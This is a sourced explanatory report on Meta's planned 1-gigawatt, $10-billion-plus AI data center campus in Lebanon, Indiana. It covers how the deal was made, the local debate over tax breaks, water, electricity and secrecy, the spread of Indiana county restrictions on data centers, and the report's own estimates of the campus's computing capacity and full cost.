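# Meta's $10 billion, 1-gigawatt data center in Lebanon, Indiana

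## What Meta is building in Lebanon and how it got there

On February 11, 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, broke ground on a data center campus in Lebanon, Indiana, a small city in Boone County about 30 miles northwest of Indianapolis. In its announcement, Meta said the campus would cost more than $10 billion and have a capacity of 1 gigawatt (GW), and called it one of its largest infrastructure investments so far. The computers there will run artificial intelligence (AI) as well as the company's older products. State and city officials welcomed the project, while some residents and consumer advocates object to its tax breaks and the water and electricity it will use.

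### The plan as announced

The site covers 1,500 acres, a little over two square miles. It lies on the north side of State Road 32, just west of the city, according to *Meta breaks ground on new $10B data center campus at LEAP* (2026), a release from Boone County EDC, the county's economic development body. Meta will build 13 buildings, according to the Indiana Economic Development Corporation's *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (2026). Ten will hold computers, and the rest will be used for warehousing, networking and administration. Kelly's *Details on long-expected Meta data center campus unveiled* (2026) puts the total floor area at four million square feet. That is about 92 acres, so the buildings will cover at most about 6 percent of the land.

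The state's official figure is ten data center buildings, but other counts are slightly higher. Bisnow's *Meta Unveils Plans For $10B Data Center Megacampus*, a real estate trade press report, gives at least 11, based on Meta's renderings, and Data Center Map's *Meta Lebanon Campus*, an industry directory entry, lists 12.

Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president of data centers, said at the ceremony that the company hopes to have the first phase online by late 2027 or early 2028, Kelly reported. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026) attributes the same dates to Peterson but applies them to the whole data center. Kelly's version fits the rest of the plan better, because Meta may build the campus in as many as six phases, and in 2024 Lebanon's mayor expected those to take a decade or longer. Neither Meta nor the state gave a completion date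 for the full campus.

Meta expects the site to support more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak and about 300 permanent ones. It has promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and water service it uses, and to spend more than $120 million on water works, roads and other public infrastructure. Two electricity cooperatives, Boone Power and the Wabash Valley Power Alliance, will supply at least part of the power.

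Lebanon is a large project even by Meta's standards. The company operates around 30 data center campuses, and Bisnow counted Lebanon as the third that Meta had planned at a gigawatt or more. The other two are Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, and Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Hyperion is the largest, with 2 GW planned, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said it could eventually grow past 5 GW.

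### What a data center does, and what a gigawatt is

A data center is a building full of computers that store information and do calculations for people elsewhere. When someone opens Instagram, a computer in a data center selects the posts and sends them to the phone. Training an AI model is heavier work. Thousands of specialized chips run an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, often for weeks, exchanging results as they go. Answering each user's question with the finished model takes more computation.

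Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A data center therefore needs large-scale cooling equipment, and because it runs day and night, it also needs uninterrupted power. In Lebanon, Meta plans to remove the heat with liquid circulating in a closed loop.

Companies usually state the size of an AI data center in units of power, because the power supply limits how many chips it can run. A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts, which is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. It measures the rate of energy use, so a campus that draws 1 GW continuously uses one gigawatt-hour of energy in an hour and 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year. Meta did not specify in its announcement whether the gigawatt in Lebanon covers only the computers or also the cooling and other equipment.

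The campus will consume a gigawatt of power to provide computing. Some coverage mistakenly describes it as a source of power, including the BIC Magazine notice *Turner Construction selected as a contractor for the Meta data center*, which says the site will "deliver" a gigawatt.

### LEAP and the state agency behind it

The campus is in the LEAP Research and Innovation District, an industrial park whose name is short for "Limitless Exploration/Advanced Pace". LEAP covers more than 9,000 acres along Interstate 65, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics (2024), so Meta's site makes up about a sixth of it. Most of the district was farmland. The Indiana Economic Development Corporation (IEDC), the state agency that recruits employers and grants them incentives, created LEAP and launched it in mid-2022.

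Matt Gentry, Lebanon's Republican mayor, told the local radio station WIBC that the district was meant to assemble and zone land and prepare the infrastructure before companies arrive (*Meta's $5B Boost to Lebanon Promises Major Growth*). A company can then buy land from the state instead of from dozens of farm families. The state's own dealings with those families went less smoothly. West of the interstate, where Meta is building, 43 landowners held 122 parcels at the time of the report. Many of them backed the project and wanted the city to annex their land, but others opposed it or had not agreed to sell. Gentry acknowledged that poor communication early on had caused friction with the IEDC.

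The state pitched LEAP mainly to manufacturers, and lists biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and advanced manufacturing as the district's target industries. The drugmaker Eli Lilly was the first company to commit, with agreements for $13.5 billion of factories and laboratories on 800 acres, and Meta was the second. By February 2026 the IEDC credited LEAP with more than $23 billion of investment since 2022. Lilly's and Meta's commitments add up to $23.5 billion, so the state's total appears to include the full $10 billion Meta has announced, even though Meta will take years to spend it.

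### Project Domino

Mayor Gentry's talks with Meta began within months of LEAP's launch. At a November 2024 council meeting, he said the first conversations had taken place nearly two years earlier, according to WIBC's *Meta Considering Massive Data Center For LEAP District In Boone County*. He told the Indianapolis Business Journal, for *Meta’s planned $800M investment in Lebanon could lead to $4.8B, mayor says*, that work on the deal had gone on for more than two years.

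For nearly all of that time, the public did not know which company was involved. The city government and others used the code name Project Domino to hide the developer's identity, according to WISH-TV's *Meta proposes $800 million data center in Lebanon*. In October 2024, David Rosenberg, then Indiana's commerce secretary, told the Indianapolis Business Journal that an undisclosed company would soon announce plans for a 1,500-acre site in LEAP. Rosenberg valued the project at $6 billion, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Meta eying LEAP district for potential $800M investment*. Gentry later confirmed that the company was Meta.

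The city disclosed Meta's name because Mayor Gentry insisted on it. Meta was "not totally comfortable" with the disclosure, Gentry told the Indianapolis Business Journal, but he argued to the company's leaders that people in Lebanon would not accept the city approving so large an investment by an unknown firm. The city named Meta as the company behind Project Domino on a Monday, and the council approved the incentives that evening, so residents had a few hours' notice at most before the vote.

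### From the council's vote to the groundbreaking

The Lebanon City Council unanimously approved incentives for Meta on November 25, 2024. WFYI's *Lebanon City Council approves plans to incentivize Meta to build* (2024) describes a package with property tax abatements (cuts granted for a set number of years) and a new tax-increment financing district, an area where officials set aside the tax on new development for local projects. The package also reserved water for Meta from the city's utility. Water was contentious because LEAP did not have enough, and a plan to pipe it in from the Wabash River had stalled earlier that year. On the afternoon of the council meeting, the utility's board had approved an agreement 4–1 to buy water for LEAP from Indianapolis, and an attorney told the council that Meta's request fit within that agreement.

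In return, Meta offered to build a first phase of four buildings for $800 million and to make an annual "community impact payment" to the city of $1.5 million for each phase it completes. An official of the county's development corporation told the council that phase one would employ 80 people, while the Indianapolis Business Journal reported up to 50.

None of this committed Meta to building yet. The newspaper called the deal tentative, and then-Governor Eric Holcomb spoke of a company still "considering" Lebanon. Meta also had to buy the land from the IEDC. Gentry expected it to finish doing so by the end of 2024, but neither Meta nor the IEDC gave a closing date when they announced the project in 2026.

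The plans also had to pass the city's plan commission. WRTV, an Indianapolis television station, reported that the commission gave the six-phase project a favorable recommendation and that the council would vote a week later. Another station, WTHR, reported a commission approval that city leaders considered a major hurdle before construction, though the council still had to decide some matters, including road closures. According to Data Center Map, Meta received permission in August 2025 to develop the campus.

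When the groundbreaking ceremony was held in February 2026, the city had known about the project for about three years and the public for more than one. Kelly, who covered the event for the Indiana Capital Chronicle, called the project the worst-kept secret in the state. Governor Mike Braun, Holcomb's successor, joined Meta's executives at the ceremony, which was held in a sports hall.

### How the plan changed

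The project Meta announced in 2026 costs more than twice as much as the one Lebanon's council had considered fifteen months earlier. It also has fewer data center buildings and less floor area, if the earlier figures in the industry directory Baxtel are right.

| | The $4.8 billion plan (from November 2024) | The plan of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $800 million for phase one, up to $4.8 billion for six phases | More than $10 billion |
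| Land | 1,400 to 1,500 acres | 1,500 acres |
| Buildings | Four in phase one; 12 data center buildings and a network facility in all, according to Baxtel | 13, of which ten are data center buildings |
| Floor area | More than 4.6 million square feet, according to Baxtel | 4 million square feet |
| Power capacity | No figure in news reports of the council's vote | 1 GW |
| Permanent jobs | 50 to 80 in phase one, about 200 in all | About 300 |

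Neither Meta nor the state explained the change, and their February 2026 announcements do not mention the $4.8 billion plan. Based on the figures in the table, the cost per square foot rose from about $1,040 to at least $2,500, so additional building space cannot explain the increase.

Some of the gap may come from how Gentry and Meta arrived at the first number. Six phases at $800 million each make exactly $4.8 billion, which suggests that someone multiplied the price of phase one by six and did not estimate the later phases separately. Rosenberg's $6 billion figure, from the month before the vote, also suggests that officials had not settled on a total for the full campus. The two totals may also cover different things. The state describes the $10 billion as the cost to "construct and outfit" the campus, and Meta's description includes spending on the surrounding community. Nobody specified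 in 2024 how much computing equipment the $4.8 billion included.

Meta's overall spending plans grew over the same months. The company spent $72.2 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025 and told investors that it might spend as much as $135 billion in 2026, according to Bisnow. A shift toward AI would explain both the campus's higher price and its smaller floor area, since a data center full of AI chips costs far more per square foot than one that stores photographs, but this is a guess. Without a power figure for the 2024 plan, it is impossible to tell how much the campus has grown in power capacity, the measure that matters most for AI.

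In 2024 Gentry did not expect the state to offer any incentives of its own, but in 2026 the IEDC announced a sales tax exemption lasting at least 35 years. To qualify, Meta must invest $1 billion within six years, a tenth of the $10 billion announced for the project.

Meta still owes Lebanon $1.5 million a year for each completed phase, as in the first plan, but it is now harder to tell what a phase includes. Phase one originally meant four buildings. The state still refers to up to six phases, and 13 buildings spread over six phases would average about two each. Meta and the IEDC did not specify in their announcements which buildings belong to each phase or when a phase counts as complete.

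### Construction since February 2026

Little has been reported about the construction. Meta has chosen Turner Construction as one of its contractors. Clinton County Daily News' *LEAP Project Keeps Moving Forward as Water Deal, Meta Campus Advance* (2026) included aerial photographs taken on March 21 and described construction across the district, which the paper said was advancing "in fits and starts". That description covers all of LEAP, including Lilly's sites, so it is weak evidence about Meta's progress.

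The next substantial local report came in August, when Gerber's *Lebanon, Jeffersonville expected to receive part of $1B Meta campaign* (2026) confirmed that construction had started earlier in the year. The article was about a new Meta fund for towns with data centers, which officials in Lebanon knew little about. In November, Indianapolis Business Journal's *LEAP District land purchase faces pushback over company’s ties to nuclear power* (2026) covered a dispute over a different buyer in the district. The IEDC said that company's plans involved radioactive isotopes for medicine. As of early December 2026, local news outlets had not reported a finished building on Meta's site or any change to the schedule Peterson gave in February.

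Meta's other Indiana data center, in Jeffersonville, offers a rough check on that schedule. Meta announced the $800 million, 700,000-square-foot project in January 2024, and in August 2026 Gerber said it was on track to open later that year, just under three years after the announcement. Lebanon's first phase was also expected to cost $800 million when Meta's involvement became public in November 2024. A similar timeline would have it open by about November 2027, at the early end of the period Peterson named, assuming phase one is still about the size it was in 2024.

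## What supporters and critics say

Meta broke ground in Lebanon during a statewide argument about data centers. At the start of 2026, Indiana had 38 in operation and another 37 planned or under construction, according to estimates in Indiana Public Media's *Indiana counties increasingly turn to local restrictions as data center development grows* (2026). Meta and the officials who recruited it think the Lebanon campus will benefit the city for decades. Some residents and consumer advocates expect the public to bear much of the cost and receive little in return. Others accept data centers but want stricter rules, fewer tax breaks and more openness than there were in Lebanon.

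### The case for the campus

At the groundbreaking, Meta vice president Rachel Peterson said the company was building the infrastructure for the next generation of AI and that Lebanon was "at the heart of that effort", according to the Indiana Economic Development Corporation. One technical reason to put so much computing in one place is that chips training a model together are easier to coordinate when they are close to each other. Developers can split the work between distant sites, but that makes it more complicated.

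In the same announcement, Mayor Matt Gentry called data centers an "essential backbone for national security, innovation, and global competitiveness". His main argument for Lebanon itself is that the campus will give the city a stable, long-term tax base, allowing it to invest in its future while keeping residents' taxes low. A data center suits that purpose because it adds a lot of taxable property but few new residents who need schools and other services. When the plan still cost $4.8 billion, WRTV reported that Gentry estimated the campus would bring in about $80 million in property tax over 15 years.

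Supporters can defend the tax breaks on the grounds that farmland yields little tax, so a data center could bring in more than the city collected before, even with a large discount. That defense depends on the assumption that Meta would not have come without the tax breaks.

In August 2026, Zuckerberg cited as evidence the Hyperion data center that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. According to his article, as described by Gerber, teachers there received $50,000 bonuses that year because the data center had increased tax revenue. Meta chose this example, and Louisiana's tax rules and Meta's deal there differ from Lebanon's.

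Meta has also promised to cover the full cost of its energy, add as much clean energy to the grid as it consumes, and restore all the water it consumes to local watersheds. Gentry told WRTV that Meta's arrival had helped with water, because having such a large user and investor let the city arrange a supply for LEAP without affecting ratepayers. A water system has large fixed costs, including pipes and pumps, and a big customer can cover a share that households would otherwise have to pay.

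Peterson presented all this as part of being a good neighbor. Kelly reported her saying that the Lebanon data center is Meta's 27th in the United States, and that since the first, the company has tried to play a positive role in the places where it builds. Andrea Kern, who runs Boone County's economic development corporation, said in August that Meta had already shown it was committed to being a good partner.

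These supporters all have a stake in the project. Meta will own the campus, the IEDC needed companies to buy its land in LEAP, and Gentry has said the project will secure LEAP's future. They also negotiated the deal, so they know it well. But many of their claims are about what Meta will do over the coming decades, and the first building has not yet opened.

### The case against it

Brian Daggy, who lives next to part of the LEAP District, objected to the city's offer of a 50 percent property tax cut and asked at what point such deals hurt the state more than they help. He told WRTV that officials do a great deal to create jobs, but "we are just chasing our own tail" because the public gains little in the long run.

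Daggy objects that the public gets too little for its money. A data center costs billions of dollars and takes up hundreds of acres, but it employs few people for its size once it is built. Researchers at Indiana University's Environmental Resilience Institute make the same observation about the industry in general. Critics argue that tax breaks for data centers are an expensive way to create jobs.

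The most prominent critic is the Citizens Action Coalition (CAC), an Indiana consumer and environmental group that has campaigned for more than fifty years. In *Data centers unifying Hoosiers in opposition*, its program director, Ben Inskeep (2026), argued against the industry as a whole. He wrote that each data center could use as much electricity as a city and millions of gallons of water a day, while receiving billions of dollars in state and local subsidies. He also warned of constant loud noise, pollution and strain on an aging power grid. These warnings are about large data centers in general and are not estimates for Lebanon, where Meta plans closed-loop cooling.

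Critics worry that other customers will end up paying for the data center's electricity supply. A supplier may have to build power plants and lines to serve a data center, and it can recover the cost from that customer alone or from all its customers. Even if the data center pays at first, the other customers could have to pay the rest if it later closes or uses less power than planned. Meta's promise to pay the full cost of its energy would meet this objection only if it covered the new equipment as well as the electricity, until the equipment is paid off.

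The size of the campus helps explain this worry. The Environmental Resilience Institute expects all of Indiana's data centers together to use more than 6.5 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, or more than 6 percent of the state's demand, up from about 1 terawatt-hour in 2025. Meta's campus alone would use almost 8.8 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at a full gigawatt. It is unlikely to reach that level by 2030, since Gentry expected its phases to take a decade or longer.

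Inskeep objected more specifically to how the water upgrades are financed. He told WRTV that LEAP's users pay for the upgrades, but the state subsidizes the upfront and financing costs through a revolving fund, which lends money out again as borrowers repay it. The fund is limited, so money that goes to LEAP is unavailable for other towns' projects until it is repaid. Gentry's claim that Meta helped protect ratepayers could still be true, because Lebanon's water customers could avoid higher bills while taxpayers in the rest of the state pay part of the cost.

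Critics also object to how officials made the decision. Lebanon's residents learned that the company was Meta only on the day the council voted. Inskeep accuses the industry's supporters of letting technology companies "operate in secrecy" and then dismissing legitimate concerns as misinformation. Secrecy would be a problem even if the deal turned out well, because residents could not check its terms or argue for better ones before the vote.

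Two weeks after the groundbreaking, opponents from several parts of Indiana met at the state library in Indianapolis and wrote notes asking Governor Mike Braun and their representatives to regulate the data center industry (Anderson, 2026, *Residents urge Braun, lawmakers to regulate Indiana's growing data center industry*). Danielle Doepke, who lives in Fort Wayne, where Google is building a large data center, wanted politicians to put quality of life ahead of technology companies. Lisa Vallee, an organizer from northwest Indiana, said communities do not have to accept these projects. "It is a choice, and we have the power," she said.

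CAC wants a moratorium, or temporary ban, on large data centers. It first called for one in October 2024, a month before Lebanon's council voted, and says it was the first organization in the country to do so. Another 26 Indiana groups had joined the call by August 2026. Inskeep does not want a permanent ban, and wrote that "we certainly need some data centers" for the internet, cloud storage and social media. He objects to the pace and purpose of the AI boom, and to a process that he thinks benefits a few people at the expense of many.

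### Data centers on different terms

Others would let companies keep building while officials tighten the rules. Janet McCabe, a senior adviser at the Environmental Resilience Institute, told Indiana Public Media that developers should build data centers in ways that minimize water use and air pollution. She emphasized transparency, saying communities want accurate information about a project's size and environmental effects, and about whether residents could end up responsible for its infrastructure or energy needs.

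McCabe cited Lake County, in the state's northwest corner, as an example of a thorough approach. Companies can still build there if they meet the requirements of the county's ordinance, which covers noise, the distance between buildings and property lines, electricity supply, energy efficiency, water, and what happens to the site when the data center closes.

Tiffany Stoner, a Democrat who won a seat in the Indiana House in November 2026, campaigned on similar ideas in a district that borders LEAP. *How the data center debate impacted Indiana's election* (Gerber, 2026) describes her proposals to give residents more say, end the tax breaks and outlaw non-disclosure agreements, which stop officials from revealing what they know about a project. Her proposals would still allow data centers, but Lebanon's deal with Meta would have been very different under them.

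The economic argument for this position is that local governments gave away too much. When data centers first came to Indiana, many local officials did not understand how much bargaining power they had, according to the Indiana University economist Justin Ross, who studies public finance (Gerber, 2026, *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers*).

Randy Figg, a county councilman in northern Indiana, voted in 2024 for a large package of tax breaks for Amazon after economic development officials indicated that the company would otherwise walk away. He now doubts that it would have, and regrets the vote. Lebanon's council approved Meta's incentives, also in 2024. Figg's experience is a reason to ask what Lebanon could have obtained by holding out, although it does not show that Meta was bluffing or even that it made a similar threat.

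Like this group, CAC's Inskeep wants stronger environmental safeguards, consumer protection, transparency and public involvement. The two groups differ mainly on timing. CAC wants construction of large data centers in the state to stop while officials work out the rules, whereas McCabe talks about safeguards while proposals move forward.

### Governor Braun's shift on tax breaks

Mike Braun, the Republican governor, has supported data centers throughout 2026 but has added conditions over time. At the Lebanon groundbreaking in February, he said they would raise wages. But he also said projects could not come "at the expense of Hoosiers' quality of life or their electric bills", Kelly reported. (A Hoosier is a person from Indiana.) Braun said ratepayers were already fatigued and should not carry the burden of economic development.

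The governor presented protecting ratepayers partly as a communication problem, telling the crowd it was "the narrative that we need to explain". In the official announcement, he praised Indiana's "business-first environment". The state granted Meta a long exemption from sales tax.

Governor Braun, who had earlier raised concerns about electric bills, said at an energy conference on November 16 that he still supported data centers but that they should not receive local tax abatements. Gerber quoted him as saying that "these are the richest companies in the world" and "they should be enhancing the community." Lebanon's council had approved this kind of tax break for Meta before Braun became governor.

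Braun's change of emphasis was limited to local abatements. Qualifying data centers remain exempt from state sales tax, so the state can keep offering a large incentive while asking cities and counties to stop offering theirs. He spoke thirteen days after his party lost many Indiana House seats in an election in which opposition to data centers was a prominent issue. That may have influenced him, but the timing alone does not prove it.

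### What Indiana voters think

Nearly 70 percent of Indiana voters oppose building new data centers, according to a poll for the news organization Free Press Indiana that Gerber cited. Bellwether Research surveyed 896 registered voters from October 8 to 11, 2026. The results cover the 839 it considered likely to vote and have a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, according to Odendahl (2026) in *Polling results illuminate Hoosier voters’ discontent*.

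The poll cannot measure opinion in Lebanon, because Boone County has about 1 percent of the state's population and a representative sample of 839 would include only eight or nine of its voters. Despite opposition to data centers, few Indiana voters ranked them as their top concern, according to *Here's where Indiana candidates stand on data centers before Election Day* (Cassel, 2026).

Opinion in Indiana is much like national opinion. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in a spring Gallup poll, about seven in ten American adults opposed an AI data center near them and 27 percent favored one. Inskeep's claim that seven in ten Americans oppose data centers in their community matches that result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) put opposition to local data centers at 61 percent in June and July, up 12 points from four months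 earlier. The questions differ, so small gaps between these polls and Indiana's mean little.

The Annenberg survey also suggests that growing fear of AI does not explain the sharp rise in opposition to nearby data centers. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at about 39 percent while that opposition grew. People seem to be reacting more to the buildings and their effects than to AI itself.

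The November 2026 election was a rougher measure of how much voters care about data centers. Stoner, whose district borders LEAP, defeated the Republican incumbent, Becky Cash, and thought the issue had helped. In northwest Indiana, another Democrat, Ryan Kominakis, beat Ed Soliday, a twenty-year incumbent who wrote a 2019 bill to attract data centers to the state. Democrats gained 16 seats in the Indiana House and ended the Republicans' supermajority. Kerwin Olson, CAC's executive director, had no doubt that data centers contributed.

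Not every candidate who opposed data centers won. Ryan Price, a Democrat who campaigned hard against them in a district near Meta's Jeffersonville site, lost badly. So did Carrie Syczylo, who opposed a Google campus under construction in Monrovia, where she lives. Michelle Higgs, whose group Indiana Rural Summit supports rural candidates, partly blamed the habit of voting for a single party in strongly Republican districts. Odendahl reported that voters were also growing dissatisfied with Republicans in general before the election. Data centers probably helped some candidates in close races, but the results do not show how many votes the issue changed.

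### Local bans and moratoriums

By May 2025, before Meta broke ground, a grassroots movement had helped stall several data center projects in northwest Indiana, according to InkFreeNews' *Data Center Wave Stalls As Indiana Communities Push Back* (2025). One member, former schoolteacher Wendy Reigel, was just learning what a data center was a year earlier, and then heard about a plan for one next to her home.

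County governments soon began restricting data centers, starting with Marshall County, followed by White and Putnam, according to WFYI's *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers* (2026). GIANT fm's *Marshall County Commissioners Enact Permanent Ban on Data Centers* reports that Marshall replaced its initial one-year moratorium with a permanent ban, which its leaders thought might be the first in Indiana.

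The number of counties with restrictions grew quickly during 2026:

| When | Counties with any restriction, out of 92 | Counties with a moratorium or ban |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Nearly a third | No separate count |
| August 2026 | 40 | 27 (24 moratoriums and 3 bans) |
| October–November 2026 | More than half | 36 |

The July figure comes from WFYI and the August figures from the Environmental Resilience Institute. The most recent figures come from Gerber and from *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (Cassel, 2026). The sources may have counted slightly differently, but the increase is too large for that to explain it.

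Thirty-six Indiana counties, or 39 percent, have a moratorium or ban on data centers. Most of these measures are probably temporary, as they were in August. The "more than half" figure overstates how many counties have blocked data centers because it also includes those that allow them but regulate where or how companies can build them.

In May 2026, the plan commission of Miami County, north of Indianapolis, backed an ordinance for data centers and voted to lift the county's temporary ban, although hundreds of residents came to object. Gerber (2026) reported in *How data centers are defining some local Indiana elections* that Jason McClure, an apple farmer, filed to run for county commissioner the next day. The incumbent, who had voted for the ordinance, won with at most 45 percent of the vote, since McClure, running as an independent, received 36 percent and the Democrat 19 percent.

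On August 19, 2026, Marion County, which contains Indianapolis and borders Lebanon's Boone County, approved a temporary ban on new data centers but exempted three projects it had already approved. A similar ban in Boone County or Lebanon would probably not affect Meta's campus, because Meta already has permission and has started building.

In early February, the week before Meta's groundbreaking, a company withdrew its request to rezone land in Indianapolis for a data center after neighbors objected. While counties added restrictions, state lawmakers were considering ways to encourage cities and towns to approve data centers, according to Axios' *As another data center stalls, Indiana lawmakers try to sweeten the pot* (2026).

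A 2026 state law, HEA 1210, gives communities that host data centers a share of the sales tax that the data center companies save. In June, Franklin County's draft ordinance, *Data Center Regulations* (2026), proposed to permit data centers under local rules and require this payment. One of its stated aims was a net financial gain for the county.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about fairness. Nobody disputes that officials withheld Meta's name for most of the negotiations, for example, only whether they should have. But much of the argument depends on five factual questions:

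1. **Size and cost:** How much computing will a gigawatt provide, and how much will Meta actually spend to build and equip the campus?
2. **Electricity:** Will Meta pay for all the power plants and lines the campus needs, or will other customers pay for some of them?
3. **Water:** How much will the campus use, and can the region supply it without leaving other users short?
4. **Taxes:** How much will Lebanon and Indiana receive after the tax breaks, and how much will they give up?
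5. **Jobs:** How many lasting jobs will the campus create, and how many of them will go to people who live nearby?

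## How much computing a gigawatt provides and what it will cost

Meta's announced cost of more than $10 billion is about right for the campus's buildings, power equipment and cooling, but probably too low to include its AI chips. With chips, the campus would cost roughly $25 billion to $38 billion. The range is wide mainly because Meta has not explained what its 1-gigawatt figure covers.

### What the gigawatt measures

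The electricity that runs a data center's computers is called IT power. The rest of the site's electricity goes to cooling, lighting and other overhead. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large AI data centers, estimates that a site's total power is 20 to 50 percent higher than its IT power. Together, the 99 sites it covers have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total power, an overhead of about 30 percent.

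If the Lebanon data center's 1 gigawatt (GW) is its total power, about 670 to 830 megawatts (MW) will be left for the computers. If the gigawatt covers only the computers, the whole campus will need 1.2 to 1.5 GW.

Louisiana Economic Development's announcement of Hyperion's expansion, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, gives that campus "5 gigawatts of IT capacity", which is more precise than the Lebanon announcement. Meta's 1-gigawatt figure for Lebanon may also refer to IT capacity, but neither the company nor Indiana has confirmed this.

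The gigawatt is a maximum. According to Epoch AI, data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If the campus has 1 GW of total power, it would use about 5.3 to 7 terawatt-hours a year, compared with almost 8.8 at full capacity.

### What the $10 billion may leave out

Meta did not mention chips when it announced the $10 billion. The state's phrase "construct and outfit" could include chips or only electrical and cooling equipment.

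Typical costs suggest that Meta's $10 billion figure leaves out most or all of the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works, and $26 billion for servers and the network that connects them. At those rates, Lebanon's land, buildings and utility works would cost $8 billion to $10 billion if the gigawatt is total power, or $12 billion if it is IT power. Both estimates are close to Meta's figure. The servers and network would add at least $17 billion.

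Meta's deal for its Hyperion campus offers a check on the cost per gigawatt. In October 2025, Meta (2025) put the cost of the campus's buildings and "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure" at about $27 billion, a description that does not include servers. Meta was then planning a little over 2 GW there, so the cost without servers was roughly $13 billion per gigawatt.

Meta's other Indiana data center, in Jeffersonville, had an even larger gap between its announced price and its estimated cost. Epoch AI's *Meta Jeffersonville* estimates the cost at $6.7 billion for 178 MW of IT power, more than eight times the $800 million Meta announced. It estimates the site's computing capacity at 203,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the output of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. Epoch AI thinks Jeffersonville uses Nvidia's more powerful B300, so the actual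 number of chips would be lower.

Chips explain only part of the gap in Jeffersonville. By Epoch AI's standard, land, buildings and utility works alone would cost about $2.1 billion for a site that size. Meta may have built more cheaply than average, or the price it announced in January 2024 may have become outdated as the company adapted its plans for AI. Meta made a more drastic change in Texas, where it demolished a partly built data center and replaced it with one designed for AI, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Temple*.

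### An estimate for Lebanon

Epoch AI does not appear to have published an entry for the Lebanon data center. That is not evidence against the project, because Epoch AI focuses on data centers due within two or three years and estimates that it covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

The figures below are therefore this report's own estimates, based on applying Jeffersonville's ratios of about 1,140 H100-equivalents and $38 million per megawatt of IT power to a campus of Lebanon's size.

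| | If 1 GW is total power | If 1 GW is IT power |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 670–830 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Computing with chips like Jeffersonville's | 760,000–950,000 H100-equivalents | 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
| Computing with the newer chips projected for Hyperion | 1.7–2.1 million H100-equivalents | 2.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Cost, including chips | $25–31 billion | $38 billion |

Newer chips would provide much more computing from the same power. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 5.24 million H100-equivalents from 2,064 MW by the end of 2029, about 2.2 times as much computing per megawatt as in Jeffersonville. Lebanon's first phase will open in late 2027 at the earliest, and the rest may take a decade, so Meta will probably install chips at least as efficient as Hyperion's in much of the campus.

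The cost might change much less, since Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time. It therefore uses the same cost per gigawatt for every site and year, and its $6.7 billion estimate for Jeffersonville is the site's power multiplied by that standard cost. Meta has not published what it spent there, and Epoch AI notes that real costs vary with the hardware, the discount a buyer negotiates and local wages.

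The biggest unknown is how much of the campus Meta will use for AI. The estimate assumes the whole campus will be for AI. Buildings full of ordinary servers for Meta's older products would provide much less AI computing and probably cost less.

Jeffersonville also offers a rough test of what the gigawatt measures. Its two buildings have about 89 MW of IT power each, so ten like them would have 890 MW. Scaling by floor area instead gives about 1,020 MW. Both results are above 830 MW, which slightly favors the view that Meta means IT power and that the higher cost is right. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, and because Meta's designs vary a lot. Hyperion, for example, will have about twice as much power per square foot as Lebanon.

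### Lebanon among the largest sites

If the campus were finished today, it would rank between third and fifth by IT power among the U.S. sites Epoch AI tracks. The four largest are Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee (1,246 MW); an Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses (1,037 MW); OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW); and Meta's Prometheus (676 MW).

Those sites are still growing, and others will overtake them. The table starts with the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, but uses a newer figure for Hyperion. The Prometheus figure comes from Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*.

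| Site | Company | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 2,064 MW | 2029 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate, New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 1,022 MW | 2028 |
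| Lebanon, Indiana | Meta | 670–1,000 MW (estimate above) | No date given |

Meta's Lebanon data center will be very large, but not the largest in Indiana. The one in New Carlisle already has more IT power than Meta plans for Lebanon and should eventually have about twice as much.

### How Hyperion grew

Hyperion's initial headline figures were almost the same as Lebanon's. When Meta announced it in December 2024, it was a $10 billion project with 4 million square feet of floor space, according to Tom's Hardware, although its planned capacity was already more than 2 GW. In July 2026, Meta expanded the plan to more than $50 billion, nearly 10 million square feet and 5 GW.

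Hyperion's announced price rose fivefold while its capacity rose about two and a half times, so the price per gigawatt doubled from about $5 billion to $10 billion. That is about the same as Lebanon's, and it probably leaves out chips too. At Epoch AI's standard cost, 5 GW of IT power with chips would come to about $190 billion. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to cost $78.2 billion by the end of 2029, when it will have less than half of its planned power.

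The site also grew. Meta began with 2,250 acres and later quietly bought another 1,400, Fortune (2026) reported, and the local utility now plans ten gas power plants for the campus instead of three. Lake (2026) reported in *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* that many residents felt the biggest decisions had been made before they understood the project's scale.

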